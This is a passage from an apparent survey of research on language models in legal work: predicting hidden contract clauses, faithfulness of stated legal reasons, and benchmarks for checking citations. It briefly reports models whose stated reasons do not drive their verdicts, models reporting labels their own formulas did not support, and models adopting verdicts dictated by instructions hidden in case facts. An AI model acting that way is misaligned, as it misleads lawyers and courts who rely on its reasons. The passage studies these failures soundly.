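A larger test used 119 commercial contracts from EDGAR, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. A model outside the test group wrote the questions, and each of the six models answered every question once. They were right 87% of the time, with individual scores from 84% to 92%. Companies filed 112 of the contracts after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had finished training, and both models did as well on those 112 as on the whole set.

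The researchers also had a model judge whether each hidden term followed the usual legal or market default or departed from it. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Hidden term | Contracts | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the default | 97 | 545 (93.6%) | 37 |
| Departs from the default | 22 | 79 (59.8%) | 53 |
| All | 119 | 624 (87.4%) | 90 |

Unusual terms appeared in 18% of the contracts and accounted for 59% of the errors. Experts might classify some of the terms differently, but the gap is large. Arbel and Hoffman note that 60% is still higher than the score of every human group they tested. But those groups answered questions about three other contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would do on these 22.

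### Prediction and entailment

The visible part of the contract entails the hidden term only if it guarantees what that term says. A reasonable prediction only has to be more probable than the alternatives given the visible text, and it is correct if it matches what the parties wrote.

The visible part of the bottle contract appears to be neutral, because the same prices, volumes and production runs could accompany a clause requiring Milo's to pay only for signed orders. A strict reader would decline to choose, but the test didn't allow that. The answer "Milo's must pay" therefore counts as over-entailment under strict labels but as a success in this experiment.

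A model can meet both standards if it reports its answer honestly. Saying "The contract makes Milo's pay" would go beyond what the visible text supports. The model could instead say "A contract like this probably makes the buyer pay for stock produced to its forecast," which states only a likelihood. Experiments of this kind can test whether such claims are reliable.

A probability offered to a court also has to be accurate. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a manufacturer's lawyer telling a court that a model assigns a probability of 87% to one reading of a silent contract and 11% to another. Their experiment measured how often the models' chosen answers were correct. It did not test whether answers assigned a probability of 87% are correct 87% of the time. The models' average accuracy would also mislead the court about most contracts, because the models did better than average on ordinary terms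 and much worse on unusual ones.

### From a hidden term to a real gap

CKS and Milo's signed the inventory clause, so a correct prediction of it identifies something they agreed to. When a contract never included a term, correctly predicting what similar companies usually write does not prove that the parties agreed to it, and a court would still ask whether the deal needs the term.

The value of a prediction depends on why the parties were silent. If they shared an understanding and didn't think it worth writing down, the experiment imitates the problem fairly well. If nobody thought of the event, the model is estimating what they would have agreed. But parties sometimes leave a point vague because they know they disagree and don't want to lose the deal. They then have no shared intention to recover, although a model asked for a prediction may still give one. Arbel and Hoffman accept that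 their results provide little evidence about such cases. They believe that most live disputes are of the other two kinds, but call this a guess.

A negotiated term may also be easier to recover than one that never existed, because it leaves traces, such as other clauses that refer to it or a price that reflects the risk it allocates. The sentence about commission in the musician's contract is one such trace. Arbel and Hoffman recognize this problem but respond that parties tend to write down what is *not* obvious, which would make written terms harder to predict. But the gaps that reach court may disproportionately involve events nobody foresaw, since parties tend to settle when the outcome is predictable. Hiding clauses can't show which effect is larger, because it only tests terms that were written down.

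### The dispute over generative interpretation

The experiment was partly a reply to critics of *generative interpretation*, the use of language models to estimate what a contract means, including how to fill its gaps. Arbel and Hoffman proposed the method in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, welcomed the proposal but noted that the method estimates what words typically mean, not what the parties intended.

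Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, repeated one of the original case studies. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model in the original study favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favored the first by more than 2 to 1. Small changes in wording also reversed the later model's preference. It gave "first" twice the probability of "second" in "the ___ filing", but gave "second" five times the probability of "first" in "the date of the ___ filing".

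When the question was posed as multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet chose option A more than 90% of the time, whichever filing it named. Two models can therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the contract. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, chose the second filing in both orders. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show why a single confident answer is not enough to rely on.

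Grimmelmann and colleagues also argued that no experiment could show that such a method gives correct results, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The 2024 proposal defined accuracy as getting as close as possible to what the parties would have said. The proposal's argument is circular if the model supplies the best available guess about what they would have said.

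Hiding a clause avoids the circularity because the researchers can check the prediction against a document that the model didn't write. This works well for hidden terms. It doesn't help with the prenuptial agreement, where both spouses could read the clause but disagreed about what it meant, because even a word-for-word prediction would reproduce the ambiguity.

The other main objection is that a model's answers depend on the wording of the question. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn that a judge could reverse a model's answer about ordinary meaning with a slight and possibly unintended change of wording. They tested one small model on two phrases and present the result as a proof of concept. For broader evidence, they cite Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, which examined how models'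 judgments on five disputes changed when the questions were rephrased.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi's figures are less alarming than they look. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict flipped in at most 3% of 2,000 rephrasings for two of the disputes, 2% to 9% for a third, and roughly 30% to 50% for the other two. All five came from hard appellate cases, and users can at least take an unstable answer as a warning that the question is close. They also calculate that the models' answers about ordinary meaning were about as far from the average human answer as a typical person's were. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't show how often a person would change an answer after a small change of wording.

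Their own experiment accounts for sensitivity to the order of the options by randomizing it. It is less informative about sensitivity to wording, because neutral researchers described the disputes, whereas in a lawsuit each side's lawyer would. In the test with 145 agreements, they asked separately whether each party should win, and even this simple change of framing produced conflicting answers about 15% of the time.

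As a remedy, they suggest that parties specify in the contract which model to use and how to question it, before anyone knows who will benefit. Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt this would work, because the wording that matters depends on the dispute. If parties could foresee the dispute well enough to agree on the question, they could agree on the answer instead.

### Why errors on unusual terms are hard to notice

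Suppose a lawyer tries a model on twenty credit agreements. At the 95% accuracy the models achieved on such agreements, it would get nineteen right, and the lawyer would reasonably start to trust it. Suppose the next contract is a license like the one all six models failed on in the 119-contract test, which let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. Licenses usually require consent, so a prediction that this one does would look right to the lawyer too. The lawyers who expected signed purchase orders in the bottle contract made the same kind of mistake without using a model.

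Asking a second model is of limited help because the models tended to fail on the same contracts. All six gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right for 87 of them. Agreement therefore usually indicated a correct answer, but in both exceptions the actual term departed from the default. Rephrasing the question might not expose such an error either, since a model that strongly favors one answer can be consistently wrong.

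The researchers could tell which terms were unusual only because they had the hidden clauses. They tried twice to predict in advance which contracts would be difficult, and succeeded once. The type of contract or provision gives some indication of difficulty, since the models scored 98% on promissory notes, 76% on employment agreements and 61% on indemnification provisions, which determine who pays for certain losses. Arbel and Hoffman would not use the method for one-off deals with unusual terms unless the parties had agreed to it in the contract.

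## Whether the stated reasons cover and drive the decision

In the test on the bottle contract, the models usually answered correctly that Milo's had to pay, but always got the price wrong. A lawyer who doesn't already know the right answer has to judge the model's answer by its stated reasons. Those reasons may leave out something the decision requires. Or they may be complete but have no influence on the answer, which is a failure of reasoning faithfulness. Researchers look for omissions by comparing an answer with a list of required grounds. To test for influence, they change one of the grounds and see whether the answer changes.

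### Five checks on a correct answer

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) describes an insurance claim that missed its deadline. A valid waiver excuses the lateness, but the claim fails for lack of coverage. One LLM answer rejects the claim because it was late. Another recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Both reach the right result, but a claimant who relied on the first answer might appeal on the waiver, win that point and still lose. The first answer's reasoning would also wrongly reject a late claim with both a valid waiver and coverage.

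The benchmark applies five checks to each answer:

| Check | What the answer must do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgment on the rule that governs it | Apply the rules on deadlines, waivers and coverage |
| Condition | Judge every required condition correctly | Find that the deadline is no obstacle and that coverage is missing |
| Evidence | Support each judgment with the facts supplied | Point to the waiver and to the facts that rule out coverage |
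| Aggregation | Combine all the judgments as the rules prescribe | Explain that the claim fails on coverage despite the waiver |
| Outcome | Give the right final answer | Reject the claim |

The answer that relies on the deadline passes the outcome check but fails the condition check. An answer has complete grounds only if it passes all five checks. Zhao and colleagues call this stated support a "warrant", using the word more broadly than Toulmin, who used it for the rule that justifies a conclusion.

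The researchers collected 452 cases on public policy, contracts, administrative rules and basketball player transactions. Six open-weight models answered each prompt sixteen times. For each response, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the claims in the model's written reasoning without seeing the reference answer, and a program compared this list with the required grounds. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority judgment matched the automatic label in 87% of them.

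### Correct answers with missing grounds

The table shows how often each model was right and what share of its correct answers had incomplete grounds. The last column gives that share without the aggregation check. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Incomplete grounds | Incomplete, ignoring aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
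| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4 | 36.7 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7 | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Average | 69.4 | 40.2 | 35.7 |

The two DeepSeek models, the oldest of the six, raise the average considerably, and the other four average 29%. None of the six was among the strongest systems by late 2026, so the rate for current leading models is unknown and may well be lower.

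A valid argument can also fall short of the standard by being incomplete. In one contract case, the model had to answer "negative" if the contract contradicted at least one of three conditions. It judged all three correctly and answered "negative" because the contract contradicted the condition about retaining information. One contradiction is enough for that answer, so the argument is valid. The benchmark still marked it incomplete because the model's final step did not mention the other two conditions.

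Dropping the aggregation check removes this kind of failure, and the average falls only to 35.7%. Some of the remaining failures may still be a matter of presentation, since a model can apply a rule correctly without mentioning it. About 32% of the incomplete answers failed only the rule-use check because they did not connect a judgment to the rule behind it. The reader also never sees this reasoning, because the final answer was a single label, so the graded text is closer to working notes than to a legal memo.

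Zhao and colleagues told the models to state every condition, applicable rule, piece of supporting evidence and step in combining them. The average share of incomplete answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models wrote this in prose and to 38.8% when they filled in a form. These small drops suggest that brevity isn't the whole explanation. Most of the gap isn't due to a missing instruction, although the models may have followed the instruction badly.

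Failures of the evidence check are closest to an unstated assumption. In one case, eligibility depended on whether a soldier had received treatment for a disability and was likely to have been discharged because of it. The file recorded that the applicant's father had served in the army and lost a leg, but did not mention treatment or discharge. The model wrote, "He lost a leg, likely discharged," then correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient because nothing established the treatment. The guess about the discharge did not affect this answer, but if the file had recorded the treatment, the same guess would have supported a "yes" that the file did not justify.

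An earlier study, *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap using a different standard. It used 175 multiple-choice questions about US civil procedure and supplied the relevant law with each one. GPT-4o chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its answers were right and had no errors in any step. The study counts a right conclusion from incomplete premises as an error.

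GPT-4o also did the grading, and its judgments could be harsh. One question asks for the legal domicile of Marla, who has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave. GPT-4o marked the statement that her intent was "somewhat ambiguous" as an error, although Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous. When people graded GPT-4 Turbo on 30 of the questions, they found errors in the reasoning behind only 3 of its 18 correct answers (17%), while GPT-4o found errors behind about 42% of its correct answers on the full set.

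### Results on contracts

The contract cases in the benchmark come from ContractNLI and require two to six separate judgments each. In the sample that the legal professionals reviewed, 30.6% of correct contract answers had incomplete grounds according to the automatic labels and 28.9% according to the reviewers. The labels are most reliable on these cases, where the reviewers agreed with 176 of 180 (98%), compared with 79% on the basketball transactions.

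Zhao and colleagues presented each contract case in three ways: with only the relevant passages, with similar but irrelevant passages added, and in a longer excerpt of the contract. The added passages made little difference. The longer excerpt reduced the share of answers with complete grounds for five of the six models, by about 5 percentage points on average and by 10 for gpt-oss-120B, the largest fall. It also changed the position of the relevant passages and the text around them, so length alone may not be the cause. But a lawyer usually has the whole contract, so the results on selected passages probably overstate how well the models would do in practice.

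One error in the contract cases resembles Convolve's dispute over its spoken disclosures. A clause protected commercial secrets and other confidential information that a party had designated as such. The question was whether all confidential information had to be designated as confidential. The model's answer was yes, which wrongly extended the requirement to commercial secrets. A company relying on this answer might wrongly conclude that a commercial secret was unprotected because nobody had designated it.

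### Whether another model notices the gap

Reviewing reasons by hand is slow, so a firm might use a second model instead. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen automatic evaluators. Fifteen were language models that received the task, the answer, its reasoning and an explanation of the five checks, but not the list of required grounds. Each estimated the probability that the grounds were complete. The other three were existing models that score answers without instructions.

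The measure of success was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen complete answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two complete answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The complete answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

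On correct answers, the best of the eighteen evaluators scored 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55.99%. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose to 70.54% when the test also included wrong answers, but this task is easier because a wrong answer automatically counts as incomplete, so an evaluator can score well just by recognizing wrong answers. The result for correct answers is the relevant one for a reviewer checking whether a plausible conclusion has the right support.

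In the case of the soldier who lost a leg, three of the evaluators gave the answer a 90%, 98% and 90% probability of having complete grounds, even though its assessment of one condition was a guess. The evaluator that gave 98% correctly wrote that the reasoning had assessed all the conditions, but it overlooked the guess.

Training helped Qwen3.5-9B recognize when an answer's grounds were incomplete. Zhao and colleagues trained it on answers labeled as having complete or incomplete grounds, and it scored 69.24% on correct answers to new cases, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained to predict only whether the final answer was right. The advantage persisted when the reviewers' labels replaced the automatic ones. Since the training and test cases came from the same four tasks, the model may have partly learned what this benchmark requires. Nobody has shown that it would recognize missing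 grounds in an ordinary legal memo.

With an AUROC of 69%, the trained model also misses many errors. Among correct answers, it caught 34% of the incomplete ones and wrongly flagged 16% of the complete ones at the threshold the researchers chose. A firm could use it to decide which answers to review first, but not to decide which ones need no review.

The evaluators did best on contracts, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 67.87% and the trained model 72.48%. GPT-5.6 Sol also extracted the claims for the automatic labels, which agreed with the reviewers on nearly every contract answer. As an evaluator, it may therefore have more trouble working out what an answer should contain than reading the answer. A written checklist would provide that information, as it did for SPEC, the system that checked unemployment claims against a list of legal requirements.

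### Swapping the legal authority

An answer that passes all five checks may still not depend on the grounds it states. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested for this by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then decides whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

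The experiment used seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. In the European Court of Human Rights cases, the swap replaced one article with another. In the US Supreme Court cases, where the model had to say whether a case belonged to a given area of law, the swap replaced that area with another. For ContractNLI, the question changed from whether the agreement required notice of a compelled disclosure to whether it prohibited solicitation. In CaseHOLD, a set of questions about which holding belongs in a court opinion, the researchers changed only the name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe".

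| Dataset | Model named the authority | Verdict changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 80–100% | 31–59% |
| US Supreme Court | 67–100% | 30–77% |
| ContractNLI | 70–100% | 43–50% |
| CaseHOLD | Not reported | 0–22% |

The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Results were broadly similar for a second pair of articles and a second pair of legal areas. The prompt told the models to name the authority, so the naming rates mainly show that they followed instructions and don't measure how often models cite authorities on their own.

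Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor indication that the verdict depends on it. They are right, because a model that names the authority nearly every time does so whether or not its verdict responds to it. But the gap between the two columns does not measure unfaithfulness. The same facts can violate both articles or neither, so even a perfect model would sometimes keep the same verdict.

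### When the verdict should have changed

ContractNLI gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers identified the cases in which the two questions have different correct answers. There were 12 such cases among the 30 contracts. A perfect model would therefore have changed its verdict in 40% of cases, and the six models tested on this dataset changed theirs in 43% to 50%. They did not change their verdicts too rarely, but they often changed the wrong ones. Subtracting the published results for the 12 cases from the totals gives this breakdown:

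| Model | Changed when the correct answers differed | Changed when they were the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |

Some totals are below 30 because a model occasionally failed to give a usable verdict. Five of the models changed their verdicts noticeably more often when they should have than when they shouldn't have. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict about half the time in both columns, so its answers show almost no sign of depending on the difference between the clauses. But with so few contracts, two or three different answers could change this result.

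For the two courts, the researchers drew new samples in which the correct answers always differed, so a perfect model would have changed every verdict. Five models changed 21% to 53% of their verdicts in the European cases and 33% to 67% in the Supreme Court cases. These results are poor, but they don't show that the models ignored the authority. A model that gives the same verdict twice gets exactly one wrong, but it might have considered Article 3 carefully and misjudged how severe the treatment had to be. That would be an error of legal judgment, and the stated reasons might still be the real ones.

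CaseHOLD has the opposite problem, because its low rates look worst but may be harmless. Without the case name, the excerpt still contains the court's discussion, which can be enough to choose the right holding, and a careful lawyer would often choose the same one. The name may therefore be redundant, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot tell whether the name is redundant or the model ignores it.

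CaseHOLD does avoid the main weakness of the other three tests, where changing the authority also changes the question. When the question changes from "Does this violate Article 3?" to "Does this violate Article 8?", the verdict could change for many reasons. For example, the model might have learned that courts rarely find torture and answered on that basis, without applying the text of either article to the facts.

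As one control, the researchers reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning. The verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases, compared with 31% to 59% when they swapped the article. Wording alone therefore accounts for some of the changes but probably not most of them. The control also shows that these models gave a different legal conclusion for no legal reason in roughly one case out of six.

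The second control used a placeholder authority with no legal standing. It changed the verdict in 10% to 52% of the European cases, and for two models it did so more often than the real Article 3. Sadhu and colleagues treat these changes as a measure of general instability, but a high rate could be a sign of careful reading. Half of the cases involved a real violation of Article 8, so a model that correctly refused to find a violation of a meaningless article would have changed its verdict in about half of them.

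Most conditions had only 30 cases per model. Qwen3-14B's rate of 31% in the European cases has a 95% interval of 14% to 48%. Few of the differences between models are statistically significant, so the rankings mean little. All seven models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The same study found that most of the models tested often adopted a verdict dictated by an instruction hidden in the case facts.

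### Reading the verdict before the model states it

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to determine when a model settles on its verdict. If it decided before considering the authority, its later discussion would be a rationalization.

At each step, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state* and converts it into probabilities for the next token, a word or part of one. The researchers applied that conversion at the end of every sentence to see which verdict was more likely at that point, a technique called the *logit lens*. If h is the hidden state after sentence t, the probabilities are:

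- P = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN rescales the numbers, W is the table the model uses to score every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" and recorded a leaning only if one was at least 1.5 times as likely as the other. The model's *commitment step* is the first sentence after which its leaning stays the same until the end. For example, if the readings after each of five sentences are unclear, no, yes, yes and yes, the model committed at the third sentence.

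The verdict in the European cases was "VIOLATION" or "NO VIOLATION", which takes up several tokens, so the researchers counted how many of the 200 most likely next tokens suggested each outcome. This method is rougher because a discussion of whether there was a violation uses similar words whichever verdict the model is likely to give.

No model committed to a decision before it first named the authority. This may not mean that the authority influenced the decision, because the models usually named it in their opening sentence, when they restated the question. The first reading was taken at the end of a sentence, so the method could hardly have detected an earlier commitment. Sadhu and colleagues accept that this could explain the result.

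They also counted how often a model named the authority again once it had committed, but this did not predict whether its verdict depended on the authority. In the European cases, Qwen3-14B named the article again 70% of the time but changed its verdict in only 31% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B named it again 33% of the time and changed its verdict in 59%. Taking repeated references to a statute as a sign of careful application would therefore favour Qwen3-14B, even though its verdict depended on the article less often.

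A more direct test would be to alter the part of the model's hidden state that represents the authority during reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. Sadhu and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it, so their results are about behavior. The same is true of the scope laundering results in the contract experiment, where models reported labels that their own formulas did not support.

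### Which phrases move a judgment

Hiding parts of the facts is another way to find out what drives a verdict. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a criminal case in which Andy and Bob argued with Charlie. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. Two models trained for legal work correctly judged that Andy had committed assault or, under Chinese law, intentional injury.

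Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases from each case. Each phrase could be visible or hidden, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the facts. For each version, the researchers recorded how strongly the model favored the original judgment. They then calculated how much each phrase or combination of phrases contributed. In a simplified version with two phrases, a and b, their joint effect is:

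- I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Here v is the model's score with only the listed phrases visible. Suppose the phrases are "bit" and "slightly injured", and the score for assault is 0 with both hidden, 1 with either one visible alone, and 3 with both visible. The joint effect is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, which is what the phrases add by appearing together. The full method also includes effects that occur when any one of several phrases is visible.

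A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then classified the phrases. For the judgment on Andy, "bit" was relevant, "morning" was irrelevant, and "with a shovel" was forbidden because it described what Bob did. The effect of a combination, which appears only when all its phrases are visible, counted as reliable if the combination had at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The *reliable ratio* is the total strength of the reliable effects divided by the total strength of all effects, ignoring whether each effect raises or lowers the score.

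Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 cases from each of five datasets. They report that more than half of the effects were unreliable, even when the judgment was correct. In the axe-and-shovel case, the ratio of reliable effects was 41.5% for SaulLM, a model trained on English-language law, and 44.5% for BAI-Law, a Chinese one.

These ratios probably exaggerate the problem because they don't account for opposing effects canceling out. For SaulLM, "with a shovel" raised the score for assault by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04. The ratio counts both as large unreliable effects, but together they changed the score by only −0.11. By contrast, "bit" and "slightly injured" both raised it, by a total of 0.81. In all but one of the published combinations of model and dataset, more than 60% of the total strength canceled out.

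The effect of "death" by itself also comes from versions of the case that hide the other nine phrases. A person who could read only that someone had died would reasonably think assault less likely than a more serious charge, so the effect does not show that the model blamed Andy for the death when it could read the whole case. The classification is also somewhat doubtful, since three of the 16 annotators considered Bob's "hit" relevant to Andy. A lawyer would want to know whether the two men had acted together.

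Chen and colleagues also found that most effects involved only a few phrases. They take this as evidence that models do not carry out long chains of reasoning. But the score measures how likely the model is to produce the judgment immediately after the facts, with no written reasoning in between. The experiment therefore cannot show what a model would do if it reasoned first, or whether any reasons it gave would match the phrases that influenced it.

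A simpler test in the same study is more convincing. In the test case, two men with a knife rob someone walking home from work, and SaulLM has to name the crime. When the victim was a judge, its answer was robbery. When the victim was a volunteer and nothing else changed, its answer was that no crime was mentioned. The victim's occupation is irrelevant to whether this was robbery, so the answer depended on a fact that no sound explanation could cite. The reliable ratio was above 80% in both versions.

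## Tests of whether a cited authority supports the claim

A law clerk checking a brief has only a sentence, a citation and the cited opinion, and must decide whether the opinion supports the sentence. Three benchmarks from 2026 tested language models on this task. Their headline results range from 97% of claims labeled correctly to more than half of the errors missed, and much of that difference comes from how the researchers built the tests.

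### Claims about New York decisions

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduced PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. Each claim imitates an *explanatory parenthetical*, the short note after a citation that describes what the case decided, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

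Lawyers nearly always cite cases that they believe support them, so real briefs contain few unsupported parentheticals. Demir and Canbaz therefore used 180 real parentheticals as examples of style and had a language model write 849 supported claims from the decisions. The model, given the full decision, then altered these claims to produce about 1,700 that the decision refutes and about 850 that it neither supports nor refutes. Demir and Canbaz label the last group "not found", which corresponds to neutral.

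The alterations followed the seven strategies below. The last column shows the range of accuracy across the seven models that later labeled the claims.

| Strategy | What the claim does | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Names the wrong statute, judge or defendant from the same decision | Refuted | 80–98% |
| Logic reversal | Reverses the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 91–99% |
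| Scope contradiction | Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 93–100% |
| Authority swap | Attributes the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 77–98% |
| Phantom citation | Brings in a relevant precedent that the decision does not cite | Not found | 24–95% |
| Unaddressed argument | Says the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses | Not found | 66–93% |
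| Missing detail | Adds a plausible fact, such as the length of a sentence | Not found | 45–97% |

Each model received the whole decision and one claim, and chose a label. Demir and Canbaz measure the most dangerous mistake with the *false entailment rate* (FER), the share of bad claims that a model accepts as supported. If y is the correct label and ŷ the model's answer:

- FER = P(ŷ = supported | y = refuted or not found)

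Calculated on the not-found claims alone, it is the rate of over-entailment among neutral examples.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
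| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Average | 91% | 4.3% | 15.4% |

All seven models accepted not-found claims more often than refuted ones. One likely reason is that a model can reject a refuted claim after finding a single conflicting sentence, but has to check the whole decision to establish that nothing in it supports a not-found claim. Much of the average difference comes from Llama, however. Without it, the average acceptance rates are 4.3% for refuted claims and 9.9% for not-found claims, and Gemini 3 Flash's two rates are almost equal.

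Gemini's lead calls for some caution. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the example parentheticals, and Demir and Canbaz name no other model as the source of the claims. If Gemini also wrote the claims, its score partly measures agreement with itself. Demir and Canbaz also report no human check of the labels across the dataset.

Some not-found labels are debatable. A decision is the complete record of what the court wrote, so a claim that the court distinguished a case it never cited is false, and "refuted" would be a reasonable answer. The choice between "not found" and "refuted" doesn't affect the false entailment rate, which counts only claims that a model accepts.

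### When the claim is right but the opinion does not contain it

In one PARCEL decision, the court affirmed an order because a rational jury could have found that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim describes the case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Section 600(2)(a) covers that offense, but the decision gives only the section number. The official label is "not found", but models often answered "supported".

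In the notation used for contracts, let P be the decision and H the claim. The missing assumption is:

- A: Section 600(2)(a) makes it an offense to leave the scene of an accident in which someone was injured.

P entails H only when combined with A, because the decision doesn't state what the section prohibits. The strict label is therefore correct if the decision is the only permitted source. Demir and Canbaz defend the label partly because the words "leaving the scene" and "personal injury" do not appear. That argument is weaker, since a good paraphrase may share no words with its source.

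They go further and treat accepting the claim as a hallucination. That seems unfair, because the decision itself cites the statute that supplies A, and anyone can look it up. The spoken-prices conclusion, by contrast, depended on a disputable reading of an undefined term. A judge would not object to this parenthetical in a brief. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a separate label, *inferential support*, for claims that follow from a source through a stated legal step, such as a definition or an incorporated rule. They warn that a strict reading can wrongly reject such claims. Their label would fit this claim if the writer also cited the statute.

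The model should still ideally flag the claim, because accepting it means relying on memory of what section 600(2)(a) covers. Memory of section numbers can fail, as when GPT-3 confused a tax provision on children with one on siblings. The most useful answer would be "supported, if section 600(2)(a) is the offense of leaving the scene", but the models had to choose one of three labels.

Cases like this probably don't explain the main result. Demir and Canbaz found the example among 27 claims that at least six of the seven models mislabeled. Even if all 27 were correct statements of law that the models accepted, they would account for only about 3 of the 15.4 percentage points. More such cases could be among the claims that fewer models mislabeled.

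### The right case and the wrong page

Verma planted errors in existing citations instead of having a model write claims. He took about 2,000 citations from federal court opinions and 750 from briefs, and kept those that offer a case as direct support for a legal proposition. This choice left out most citations introduced by signals such as *see*, so a strict standard is appropriate. He then altered the citations in one of three ways:

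- *Easy:* replace the case with one from an unrelated document.
- *Medium:* replace it with another case that the same document cites nearby.
- *Hard:* keep the case and change only the page, for example from 500 U.S. at 105 to 500 U.S. at 112.

For a citation with a page number, the model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page. Otherwise it received the whole opinion. It output yes or no with a reason.

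The fourteen model configurations flagged 93–100% of the easy swaps. On court opinions, they flagged 74–93% of the medium swaps but only 37–61% of the wrong pages. On briefs, they flagged 52–83% of the wrong pages. Those rates are less certain because the briefs contained at most 145 citations with page numbers. Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower propositions, which would make a mismatch clearer, but did not test this.

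Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms, so he also tried a stricter prompt. It told the model to check that any quoted words appear on the page, to ignore general relevance, and not to say that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The table shows results on court opinions for six of the configurations, with the ordinary prompt first and the stricter one second.

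| Model | Wrong pages flagged | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more skeptical but not more selective. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit that conclusion, since its false alarms rose by more than its correct flags. But Opus 4.6 flagged 15 more wrong pages per hundred and only one more valid citation per hundred, a ratio that a general increase in skepticism would not produce.

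When most citations are good, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than errors found. Suppose a brief has 100 page citations and five are wrong. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would find about three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95. With the stricter prompt, it would find three or four and wrongly flag about 19. Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt would find two or three and wrongly flag about five.

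### Topical overlap or memory

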